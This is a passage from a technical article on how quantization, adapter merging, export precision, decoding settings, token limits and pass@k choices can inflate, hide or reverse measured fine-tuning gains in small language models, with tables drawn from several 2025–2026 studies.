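| 4-bit baseline with its own adapter | 39.57% | 38.21% | 65.05% |
| The 4-bit adapter, merged and quantized again | 26.46% | 24.79% | 49.13% |

The adapters added 12.4 to 15.9 points over the 4-bit baselines. Merging them and requantizing removed the entire gain in all three models. The same happened on MASSIVE, where a model turns requests to a voice assistant into structured descriptions. With the adapter, Llama-3.2-1B got 63.39 percent of the descriptions exactly right. After requantization it got none right, the same as the 4-bit baseline.

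Requantization didn't always remove the whole gain. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's replies with those of a reference model, Qwen3-0.6B won 26.58 percent of comparisons as a 4-bit baseline, 54.90 percent with the adapter and 38.35 percent after requantization.

The table also shows that the apparent gain depends on the baseline. Qwen3-0.6B with its 4-bit adapter scores 12.4 points above the 4-bit baseline but only 2.1 points above the 16-bit one. Training at 16 bits added a similar 2.2 points. Most of the 12.4 points therefore probably come from repairing quantization damage, and a developer who reported the whole gain as new mathematical ability would overstate what the model learned from the training data.

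### Why a second quantization returns the baseline

In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of deletion in larger models released directly in 4 bits, and traced it to the position of the baseline's weights. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, an adapter raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4 from 49.2 to 93.0 percent. Merging the adapter and rounding to NVFP4 again lowered the score to 55.6 percent.

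In 99.4 percent of the 140,000 weight blocks the researchers checked, the representable block closest to the adapted one was the original block, without the adapter. A quantizer that minimises rounding error will therefore undo the training in nearly every block. Two more careful rounding methods did no better than plain rounding. GPTQ, which uses sample inputs to make later roundings compensate for earlier errors, kept the score at about 91 percent.

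The loss was much smaller in two very large MXFP4 models. On Banking77, gpt-oss-120B lost 0.8 of the about 18 points its adapter had added, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 2.0 of about 35. Li and colleagues tested whether the format explained the difference and concluded that the rounding rule was a better predictor. Under their MXFP4 rule, a small change to a block sometimes changed its scale, which kept the block from returning to its old values.

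Developers merge adapters because one set of weights is easier to distribute and faster to run. In one measurement by Li and colleagues, keeping the adapter separate increased the time to generate each token by 24 percent. They found two ways to merge without losing the gain. One rounds the weights throughout training, so the model learns with the values it will have after the merge. The other trains only the block scales and leaves the 4-bit values unchanged. Both kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the unmerged model.

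Many people who publish GGUF files merge the adapter into the original 16-bit weights and then quantize to Q4_K_M. Li and colleagues expect this kind of workflow to lose just as much of the training, though they didn't measure it. That should hold for a model released only in 4 bits, because converting it to 16 bits leaves its weights on the 4-bit levels. If the publisher released the model in 16 bits, its weights lie between those levels, and more of the training should survive.

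### An export that reverses most of the changes

Even converting a model to BF16 can undo training if the model is then converted to a 4-bit or smaller format. In *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) studied ternary models, in which every weight of the finished model is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. During training, each weight also has a more precise hidden value. The finished weight is zero if the hidden value is below a threshold and nonzero otherwise.

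Suppose the threshold is 1.0030 and a hidden value starts at 1.0000. Training moves it to 1.0035, which changes the finished weight from 0 to 1. The developers' export tools first convert the hidden values to BF16, which has no numbers between 1.0000 and 1.0078. The value 1.0035 rounds to 1.0000, which is below the threshold, so the finished weight is 0 again. Real weights are smaller, but the relative distances are similar.

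With a low learning rate, most weights that cross the threshold end up just past it. In one run of Falcon-E-1B, 91.2 percent of the weights that had become nonzero were within a quarter of a BF16 step of the threshold. Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned three models on GSM8K and tested them before and after export on 512 questions held back from the training set. The table gives accuracy under strict matching and the change in accuracy when the scorer takes the last number instead.

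| Model and learning rate | Strict, before export | Strict, after export | Change by last number | Weight changes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B, 0.000003 | 58.79% | 0.78% | −11.72 | 96.3% |
| BitCPM-0.5B, 0.000003 | 36.13% | 0.39% | −23.05 | 95.3% |
| BitNet 2B, 0.0001 | 58.40% | 30.86% | +7.62 | Not measured |
| Falcon-E-1B, 0.0005 | 15.82% | 16.21% | +0.20 | 0.6% |
| BitCPM-0.5B, 0.0001 | 26.37% | 26.56% | +0.20 | 4.0% |

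For Falcon-E, the reversed share covers only weights that had changed from zero to nonzero.

By the last-number rule, export reduced Falcon-E's gain from low-rate training by about a third, from 34.96 to 23.24 points above its baseline. The strict score fell further, making the gain seem to have vanished, because the model used the answer format in 97.1 percent of its answers before export and 21.7 percent afterwards. BitNet's strict score fell by almost half even though its last-number score improved.

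The fall in strict accuracy appeared again with three new random seeds for each model, but it depended heavily on the training recipe. When Sahai and colleagues doubled Falcon-E's learning rate, the exported model scored 6.25 points higher than the unexported one. When they kept the original rate but trained for four times as many steps, they detected no difference. They had chosen the low rate to study the effect, whereas Falcon-E's developers document a rate 160 times higher. At that rate the export did no harm, but the model had learned much less from this training set.

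A developer who scores the model only during training would miss the problem, because that evaluation uses the precise hidden values before export. Writing the trained −1, 0 and 1 values directly into the exported file fixed the problem. The resulting models scored between 0.4 points lower and 2.5 points higher than the unexported ones.

Researchers saw a related effect earlier with unlearning, which trains a model to forget specified material. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits could bring much of that material back. Later methods try to prevent this by concentrating larger changes in fewer weights, so that the changes are more likely to cross a rounding boundary.

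### How large are 4-bit losses in small models?

Besides affecting adapters, quantization also lowers the score of an ordinary model, and the loss varies with the task. In *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, Rahimov (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in FP16 and NF4. The table gives the range of losses as a percentage of each model's FP16 score. A negative number means the score rose.

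| Benchmark | Three models under 2 billion | Four models of 2 to 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 2.4 to 5.1 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 2.7 to 9.3 | −1.7 to 3.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −1.2 to 11.8 | −0.5 to 1.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.6 to 18.1 | −2.6 to 4.3 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 22.9, one model only | 12.2 to 19.1 |
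| HumanEval (programming) | 12.3 to 57.2 | −6.1 to 21.0 |

SmolLM2-1.7B's 18.1 percent loss on GSM8K is a fall in accuracy from 49.05 to 40.18 percent, or 117 questions. The same model lost only 1.7 points on HellaSwag. HellaSwag scoring compares the probabilities of listed options, while a GSM8K answer can go wrong at any of a hundred or more tokens.

These are single runs, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the variation in its scores is noise. The highest score, 57.2 percent, also comes from a run with a different prompt format. The smallest models' maths losses are too large to dismiss as noise.

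All seven models that Rahimov quantized had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and six of them lost less than 5 percent of their IFEval score. A model trained at 16 bits and then quantized once can evidently keep much of what it learned in fine-tuning. However, instruction tuning often takes far longer than a developer's own adapter training and probably changes the weights more.

Many users regard 4-bit losses as too small to matter, and the evidence supports that view for somewhat larger models on multiple-choice tests. Yemets and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Q4_K_M lowered its MMLU score from 55.9 to 54.2 percent, each with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.8 points. The change on an instruction-following test was well within the noise.

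*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared quantized models with their full-precision versions layer by layer and found that rounding errors, which each layer passes to the next, grow slowly in a pretrained network. This is another reason to expect small losses from quantization. Comparisons with randomly initialised networks suggest that this robustness comes largely from pretraining, and only partly from the rounded weights being close to the originals.

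But a loss that is small for most purposes can still be larger than a fine-tuning gain. In the GSM8K experiment by Wu and colleagues, training at 16 bits added 2.2 points to Qwen3-0.6B and 2.6 to Llama-3.2-1B, while quantizing their baselines lowered the scores by 10.3 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.2 points from training and lost 7.8 from quantization. If a quantized fine-tuned model were compared with a 16-bit baseline, losses of this size would exceed the gains of the two smaller models. They would hardly matter on MASSIVE, where training added around 60 points.

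A model's measured loss from quantization varies between tests, so an evaluator can't look up one figure and subtract it. Llama-3.2-1B lost 16.7 percent of its GSM8K score in Rahimov's test and 28.8 percent in Wu and colleagues' test. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 4.0 and 13.7 percent.

Quantization may also reduce the accuracy of the baseline and the fine-tuned model by different amounts, although in the Tetun test the difference was only one question. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) compared 3-bit versions of checkpoints from successive stages of SmolLM3's fine-tuning and found that some lost more accuracy than others. The final model, an average of two earlier checkpoints, was more robust than either of them. The differences may be smaller at 4 bits, where quantization is less harsh.

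### Changed answers behind a stable average

Quantization, like a change of runtime, can alter many answers without moving the average score much. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 quantization raised Gemma-3-1B's score on 2,000 HaluEval questions by 0.6 points, or 12 questions. But roughly 84 answers switched from wrong to right and 72 from right to wrong, about 7.8 percent of the total.

Quantization most often changes responses where the model was already unsure. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized versions of ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased on tests where the overall bias score showed no significant change. Between 10 and 20 percent of responses changed when the model's probability was spread over several options, compared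 with fewer than 2 percent on most of the tests when it clearly favoured one. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

Fine-tuning can alter this sensitivity. When Hua and colleagues trained models further to make them less certain, quantization changed more of their responses. The same 4-bit format could therefore change more answers from a fine-tuned model than from its baseline if the fine-tuned model is less certain, even when the two have the same accuracy at 16 bits.

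A stable score on one test is also weak evidence about behaviour that the test doesn't cover. NF4 lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by only 0.6 points, but the share of 520 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose by 18.5 points, according to a keyword detector. Refusal is largely a product of fine-tuning, so someone checking a fine-tuned model would want to find this kind of loss.

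The detector somewhat overestimates the effect. Across all eight models, it measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals. After Abbas and colleagues used human labels to correct for its errors, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

### LLM.int8() answers depend on the batch

With LLM.int8(), a model's answer to one question can depend on which other questions are in the same batch. Abbas and colleagues gave six small models the same 500 HaluEval questions in four batch arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed between 0.8 and 6.4 percent of the LLM.int8() answers, but at most 0.6 percent in float16 and 0.4 percent in NF4. When they repeated an arrangement exactly, no answer changed, so running the same command twice wouldn't reveal the problem.

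Rearranging the batches changed about as many answers as quantization did. For every 100 answers that switching from float16 to LLM.int8() changed, rearranging the batches changed 57 to 119, depending on the model.

Padding has a similar effect. Software adds filler tokens to short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length, and the model is supposed to ignore the filler. In three models tested one question at a time, padding alone changed 2.2 to 5.6 percent of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.2 percent of the NF4 answers.

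This happens because the activations are rounded. As in unquantized models, a different batch shape can slightly change an intermediate value. If that value is 2.4999 with one batch shape and 2.5001 with another, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, so a tiny difference becomes a full step. NF4 rounds only the weights, which are the same for every batch, and leaves the activations in 16 bits.

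Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the batch dependence came from how LLM.int8() chooses which activation dimensions to keep in 16 bits. The method looks at the whole batch when it chooses, so one question could affect how it treats another. With this selection turned off, five of six models still showed batch dependence. Keeping practically all activations in 16 bits reduced the dependence to the float16 level in every model.

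The effect was much larger for generated text. When the researchers shuffled the order of the 520 harmful requests, 92 percent of SmolLM2-1.7B's float16 responses stayed identical, compared with 4 percent in LLM.int8(). The detector's verdict changed for 35 of the 8-bit responses, but 15 changed one way and 20 the other, so the refusal rate moved by only about one point.

On a benchmark of 500 two-option questions, 6.4 percent of the answers is 32 answers. If that many change, the score would typically move by about six questions, or 1.1 points, by the same square-root estimate as for BF16 and FP16 runs. A gain calculated from two such scores would typically move by about 1.6 points. Using the same batches for both models removes some of this variation, but the batch shapes will still differ if the fine-tuned model has a longer chat template or writes longer answers.

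## Which decoding settings favour one model over the other?

Fine-tuning often makes a model more certain of its next token, shortens its answers or teaches it to end them properly. Each of these effects changes how much the model's score depends on the decoding settings, so the same settings can suit one model better than the other.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The temperature τ determines how sharply the probabilities follow the logits:

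pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If the best token leads a rival by 3, the odds in its favour are e³, or about 20 to 1, at τ = 1 and e⁶, or about 403 to 1, at τ = 0.5. Training that widens these leads makes a model less sensitive to temperature.

To apply a repetition penalty θ, runtimes usually divide a repeated token's logit by θ if it is positive and multiply it by θ if it is negative. With θ = 1.1, a logit of 22 falls to 20, so any token that hasn't appeared yet and has a logit above 20 now ranks higher, even under greedy decoding. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less repetitive, which changes how much the penalty affects it.

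Truncation samplers remove unlikely tokens before the random draw. Besides top-p, common ones are top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that the effect of top-p and min-p depends on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p keeps more tokens if the runtime applies temperature first. By default, llama.cpp truncates first. Truncation helps most when a model gives unlikely tokens a lot of probability, and fine-tuning can reduce the probability they get.

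An output limit that cuts off half of the baseline's answers may never affect a fine-tuned model that gives short answers and reliably produces its stop token.

Masoudian and colleagues recorded the following defaults for the three small models they tested.

| Runtime and model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.8.5, all three models | 1.0 | Off | Off | None | 16 tokens |
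| Transformers 4.57, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | None | 20 tokens |
| Transformers 4.57, Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | None | 20 tokens |
| Transformers 4.57, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 tokens |
| Ollama 0.31.1, Llama and Qwen | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | None |
| Ollama 0.31.1, Gemma | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | None |

vLLM's default limit is 16 output tokens, which is enough for the answer "18" but not for a worked solution to the problem about Janet's eggs. With this limit, a model trained to give only the number could beat a baseline that reasons correctly but at greater length.

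These values are for the versions listed and may differ in other releases. The default temperature in llama.cpp was also 0.8 when La Rosa checked its source code in July 2026.

### When the baseline runs out of tokens

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned several models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reason in Greek. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the Qwen baseline failed to reach a final answer on 670 of 1,000 Greek questions and scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2.

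The best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5 on the same set of questions, 0.7 points below the baseline's score at the longer limit. Comparing it with the baseline's score at the shorter limit would give an apparent gain of 55.7 points. Running both models at the shorter limit of 1,536 tokens could show a gain almost as large, because the fine-tuned models wrote much less. On a larger set of questions, the median reasoning trace was 1,788 tokens for the baseline and 586 for the version that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released. More than half of the baseline's traces were therefore longer than the shorter limit, which would leave no room for an answer.

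The 0.7-point loss is not itself evidence of harm, because the score varied by 7.7 points when Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one training run with different random seeds.

Fine-tuning on Greek reasoning can lengthen a model's output. The median trace of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, grew from 396 to 640 tokens, so a tight token limit would tend to favour the baseline over the fine-tuned version. Part of the increase comes from the change of language, since the baselines reason mainly in English and Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word.

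Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested two models at several limits. They were DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained from it with further reinforcement learning. Both answered the same 1,000 maths questions at a temperature of 0.6.

| Output limit | Baseline answers that hit the limit | DeepScaleR answers that hit the limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
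| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points |

More than half of DeepScaleR's 19.1-point gain at a limit of 8,000 tokens disappears at 16,000, even though both models had the same limit in each comparison. DeepScaleR had learned to finish sooner, which is useful to anyone who pays per token, but treating all 19.1 points as better mathematics would overestimate how much training improved its mathematics.

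Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL-1.5B, another model trained from the same baseline, on 542 programming problems. Both beat the baseline with a limit of 8,000 tokens but were significantly worse than it with a limit of 2,000. At the shorter limit, about 50 percent of the baseline's answers ran out of tokens, compared with 61 to 82 percent of the trained models' answers. On maths, the trained models were less likely than the baseline to run out of tokens at the limits tested.

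Even a high token limit can leave the size of a gain uncertain. On 1,060 other maths problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR gained 7.6 points over the baseline, but 7.8 percent of the baseline's answers hit the limit, compared with 0.7 percent of DeepScaleR's. Yang calculated how the gain would change if some of the baseline's unfinished, failed answers had turned out correct. It would fall to 5.7 points if a quarter had been correct, and to almost zero if all had. Assuming that all were correct is extreme, because models probably run out of tokens most often on questions they can't solve, but it gives a lower bound on the gain without another run.

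### Winning against an empty answer

When a judge compares two answers, the same problem can produce a very high win rate. *Fine-tuning an SLM on UAV combat doctrine* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes an adapter for gpt-oss-20b trained to answer questions about military drones. It reports that GPT-5.4, acting as judge, preferred the adapter's answer in 82.6 percent of 1,873 comparisons and the baseline's in 1.3 percent. The rest were ties.

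Both models could generate at most 300 tokens per answer. The baseline began with hidden reasoning, used 297 tokens on average and usually reached the limit before starting the visible answer. After the evaluation program removed the reasoning, 1,721 of the baseline's 1,875 outputs (91.8 percent) were empty. The adapter's training data contained answers without reasoning, and its outputs averaged 49 tokens.

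The published percentages imply that about 92 percent of the adapter's wins were against an empty answer. They also imply that the judge scored about 290 of the comparisons with an empty answer, or roughly one in six, as ties.

On the 154 questions that the baseline answered within 300 tokens, the adapter won 77.9 percent of comparisons and lost 16.2 percent. This is good evidence that the adapter improved more than just answer length, but the win rate may not hold for the whole test, because these questions may differ from the rest. The practitioner suggests that 800 to 1,000 tokens might have been enough for respectable baseline answers but didn't test this. For an application that allows only 300 tokens, the adapter is still a large improvement.

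### Models that don't stop and models that repeat

A higher output limit doesn't help if the baseline never ends its answer. Yang found that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B hit an 8,000-token limit on 78.4 percent of its maths answers. With a 32,000-token limit, it still reached that limit on 76.9 percent, and its accuracy remained at 4.3 percent. Two models trained from it with reinforcement learning hit the 8,000-token limit on only 2.1 and 3.2 percent of answers, and scored 26.2 and 42.1 points higher than the baseline.

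Some of those gains may come from learning when to stop. Yang used chat templates throughout, and a pretrained model may not have learned which token ends its turn. To separate this effect from better answers, an evaluator could end generation after the first complete answer and score both models again. Training can also make a model worse at stopping, as in the Baidu experiment where the further-trained model kept writing after a correct answer.

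A repetition penalty can also hurt one model much more than the other. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied one to suppress loops, the baseline lost 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model lost 9.7. Applying it to both models would have reduced the measured gain by 9.3 points. They argue that the fine-tuned model's repeated phrases are part of its reasoning, while the baseline repeats itself when it has nothing to add. A default penalty such as Ollama's could hide a gain of several points in a fine-tuned model that depends on repetition.

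### How temperature alone can reverse a gain

Suppose an answer requires 20 critical tokens, and any wrong choice makes the answer wrong. In this invented example, the baseline gives the right token a probability of 0.93 at each step and spreads the remaining 0.07 evenly over 100 wrong tokens, or 0.0007 each. The fine-tuned model gives the right token 0.95 and a single wrong token 0.05.

At τ = 1, the chance of getting all 20 tokens right is 0.93²⁰ for the baseline and 0.95²⁰ for the fine-tuned model. At τ = 0.5, the runtime squares each probability and rescales the results. The right token's new probability is then

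0.93² / (0.93² + 100 × 0.0007²) = 0.99994 for the baseline and

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.99724 for the fine-tuned model.

| Temperature | Baseline, all 20 tokens right | Fine-tuned model, all 20 tokens right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 35.8% | +12.4 points |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 94.6% | −5.3 points |

The ranking reverses because the two models spread their errors differently. In the baseline, the right token's logit is 7.2 higher than that of each of 100 wrong tokens. In the fine-tuned model, it is 2.9 higher than that of a single wrong token. At the higher temperature, the baseline makes more errors because its 100 wrong tokens have a larger combined probability than the fine-tuned model's one. At the lower temperature, the baseline almost never samples a wrong token, while the fine-tuned model still occasionally does.

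Top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove the difference, because both models give the correct token a probability above 0.9. Each would answer correctly every time, as it would under greedy decoding.

Real models vary from step to step, but reinforcement learning experiments show a similar loss of temperature sensitivity. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did worse on easy problems as the temperature rose and slightly better on hard ones. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, its accuracy changed much less with temperature. The measured gain on easy problems will therefore tend to be larger at higher temperatures.

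*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) also reports that the baseline deteriorated above a temperature of 1.0, while the model trained with reinforcement learning remained fairly stable.

Supervised training can also change the best temperature. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on tasks that combine several sampled answers. The best temperature was lowest for the pretrained model, higher for the instruction-tuned model and highest for the model trained on the task. Any single temperature will therefore probably be closer to the best setting for one model than for another.

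La Rosa measured the effect in models that people commonly run locally. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge and reasoning. Hermes-3-8B, which other developers trained from the same pretrained model, lost 19, so the difference between their scores moved 19 points in Hermes's favour. Each score comes from only 50 questions with three attempts each, so the exact figure is uncertain.

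Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that never finished or contained no readable choice. The share of answers that hit the 1,024-token limit rose by 75 percentage points for Llama and 38 for Hermes. In a sample that a language model classified, every Llama answer that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 had become incoherent, while those that hit it at 0.7 were still coherent. A longer limit could help at 0.7 but probably not at 1.3, so an evaluator has to read some of the unfinished answers before deciding what to change.

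Truncation reversed most of this damage. At a temperature of 1.3, the best sampler returned each fragile model to within six points of its score at 0.7. In models whose accuracy held up, no sampler beat ordinary sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Top-p could therefore change a gain considerably if only one of the two models loses accuracy, and hardly at all if both are stable.

Temperature can't account for every fine-tuning gain. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested each baseline at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, but none matched the fine-tuned models' combination of valid outputs and accurate random distributions. Changing the temperature preserves the order of the tokens, so it can't make a low-ranked token more likely than those ranked above it.

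### One attempt or many?

Some evaluators give a model several attempts at each question and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, usually averaged over all questions. To estimate it for one question, an evaluator can generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

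Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as it did on two competition problems in Yang's tests. The baseline solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rose from 10.9 to 41.0 percent, while pass@128 fell from 100 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on whole benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning led at k = 1, but their baselines overtook them at large k. They concluded that training had made the models more reliable at finding solutions the baselines could already find, but had not enabled them to find new ones.

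A crossing of this kind differs from a reversal caused by a chat template or a runtime, because pass@1 and pass@256 measure different quantities. Pass@1 matters to a person who reads one answer, while pass@256 matters when a program can test 256 candidate solutions and keep a correct one. A trained model can be better for the first use and worse for the second without any error in the evaluation.

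Later work found that the crossing depends on the model, the task and the training method:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a crossing on the AIME maths competition for a model with 7 billion parameters but not for one with 32 billion. On logic puzzles called Zebra Puzzles, training extended the reach of both.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite crossing in one category of tasks that required tools. The baseline led by 2.8 points with one attempt, and the trained model led by about 4 points with 64.
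- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) often found improvements at both small and large k with a modified training method. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.6 points at k = 1 and 0.8 points at k = 256. The smaller gain is only four problems.

Yang questioned whether many of the published crossings were statistically reliable. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with output limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one model showed both a reliable lead at small k and a reliable loss at large k, and that result was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for testing several models.

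With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, the crossing, from leading the baseline at low k to trailing it at high k, was reliable for both 1.5-billion-parameter models but for neither of the two 7-billion-parameter models. DeepScaleR led its baseline by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 points at k = 128. In 128 attempts per problem, it solved 12 problems that the baseline didn't, but failed on 33 that the baseline solved. Truncation doesn't explain the loss, because DeepScaleR usually completed its answers on those 33 problems and often repeated the same wrong one.

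The choice of k can reverse a comparison between training methods. Yang trained a baseline model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. At k = 1, one GRPO version gained 23 points over the baseline and the supervised version gained 12. At k = 4,096, all four GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems than the baseline, although each of those differences was individually within the noise. The supervised version still solved 24 more than the baseline, a reliable difference.

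The token limit and temperature also affect pass@k. In Yang's tests of DeepScaleR on one fixed set of questions, the two models' pass@k curves did not cross up to k = 64 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but there was a reliable crossing with 32,000. The shorter limit had cut off so many baseline answers that it hid the baseline's advantage at large k. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems and measured pass@256 at 58.25, 61.40 and 59.10 percent for temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A difference of two or three points at large k could therefore depend on the sampling temperature.

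## Which published gains shrank or reversed when the baseline was rerun?

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning could raise a small model's maths score by 20 points or more with hardly any useful feedback. Some rewarded the model at random, some rewarded it for its own confidence, and one trained it on a single question. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers with scores that the model's publisher or an independent evaluation had measured for the same untrained models. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low, which could explain their gains. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the publisher's or independent evaluation.

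Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, lists the fault suspected in each paper:

- *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random or deliberately wrong rewards. Its baseline was far below the model's usual score.
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded confident answers. On GSM8K it required the answer after the marker "####", which untrained models often left out. With the more common `\boxed{}` format, the baseline beat the trained model.
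- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supposedly used too low a temperature and evaluated the two models differently.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) also rewarded confidence. Its baseline had no worked examples and a poor answer format. With worked examples, the untrained model did at least as well as the trained one.
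- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* trained models to make the reference answer more probable. It used a temperature of 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against.
- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* rewarded confidence too, and used a very low temperature, such as 0.1.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers that agreed with the model's own majority vote. The suspected cause of its low baseline is the temperature or the prompt.

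Chandak and colleagues describe these diagnoses as guesses, and at least one looks doubtful. Wang and colleagues report using a temperature of 0 for MATH500 and 0.6 for the smallest benchmarks, with the same prompt template and output limit for all Qwen models. They do report a small mismatch between the baseline, which they downloaded from Hugging Face, and the trained models, which they saved with their training software. When they saved the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same software, its MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 39.6 percent, which they attribute to numerical precision.

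The table shows recalculated MATH500 gains for two of the papers. The better baselines come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, for which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran many models under one standard setup. The first six rows are from *Spurious Rewards* and use Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last is from the one-example paper and uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| What earned a reward | Paper's baseline | Better baseline | Trained model | Reported gain | Recalculated gain |
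|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using `\boxed{}` | 49.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | +16.4 | +1.5 |
| Chance | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 74.0 | +24.6 | +9.7 |
| Correct answers to one question | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.8 | +24.4 | +9.5 |
| Majority answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 75.9 | +26.5 | +11.6 |
| Correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | +28.8 | +13.9 |
| Correct answers to one question (1.5B) | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | +37.6 | +21.9 |

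All seven gains shrink, but none reverses. The gain from rewarding the use of `\boxed{}` falls to only seven or eight questions out of 500, which could easily be noise. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, makes a similar rough correction and also concludes that some of the claimed improvement remains.

One gain that Prabhudesai and colleagues reported becomes a loss against the rerun baseline. Their trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 55.9 percent on MATH500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 57.5 percent for the untrained model. The difference of eight questions is again within noise. The three other Qwen models still beat the better baselines by 5.2 to 24.8 points, although they were trained on the MATH500 questions themselves, without the answers.

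Whether confidence training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K depends on which run of the untrained model is used as the baseline. The trained model scored 64.5 percent. According to the summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the untrained model does better than that when it can answer in `\boxed{}`. But *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 59.4 percent for the untrained model with Qwen's own evaluation program, which would leave the trained model five points ahead.

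### The correction is also a crossed comparison

Chandak and colleagues didn't rerun the trained models, so their recalculated gains compare a baseline score from one setup with a trained model's score from another. If the better setup would have added 15 points to the trained model's score, as it did to the baseline's, then the original gain was correct and the recalculated one is 15 points too small.

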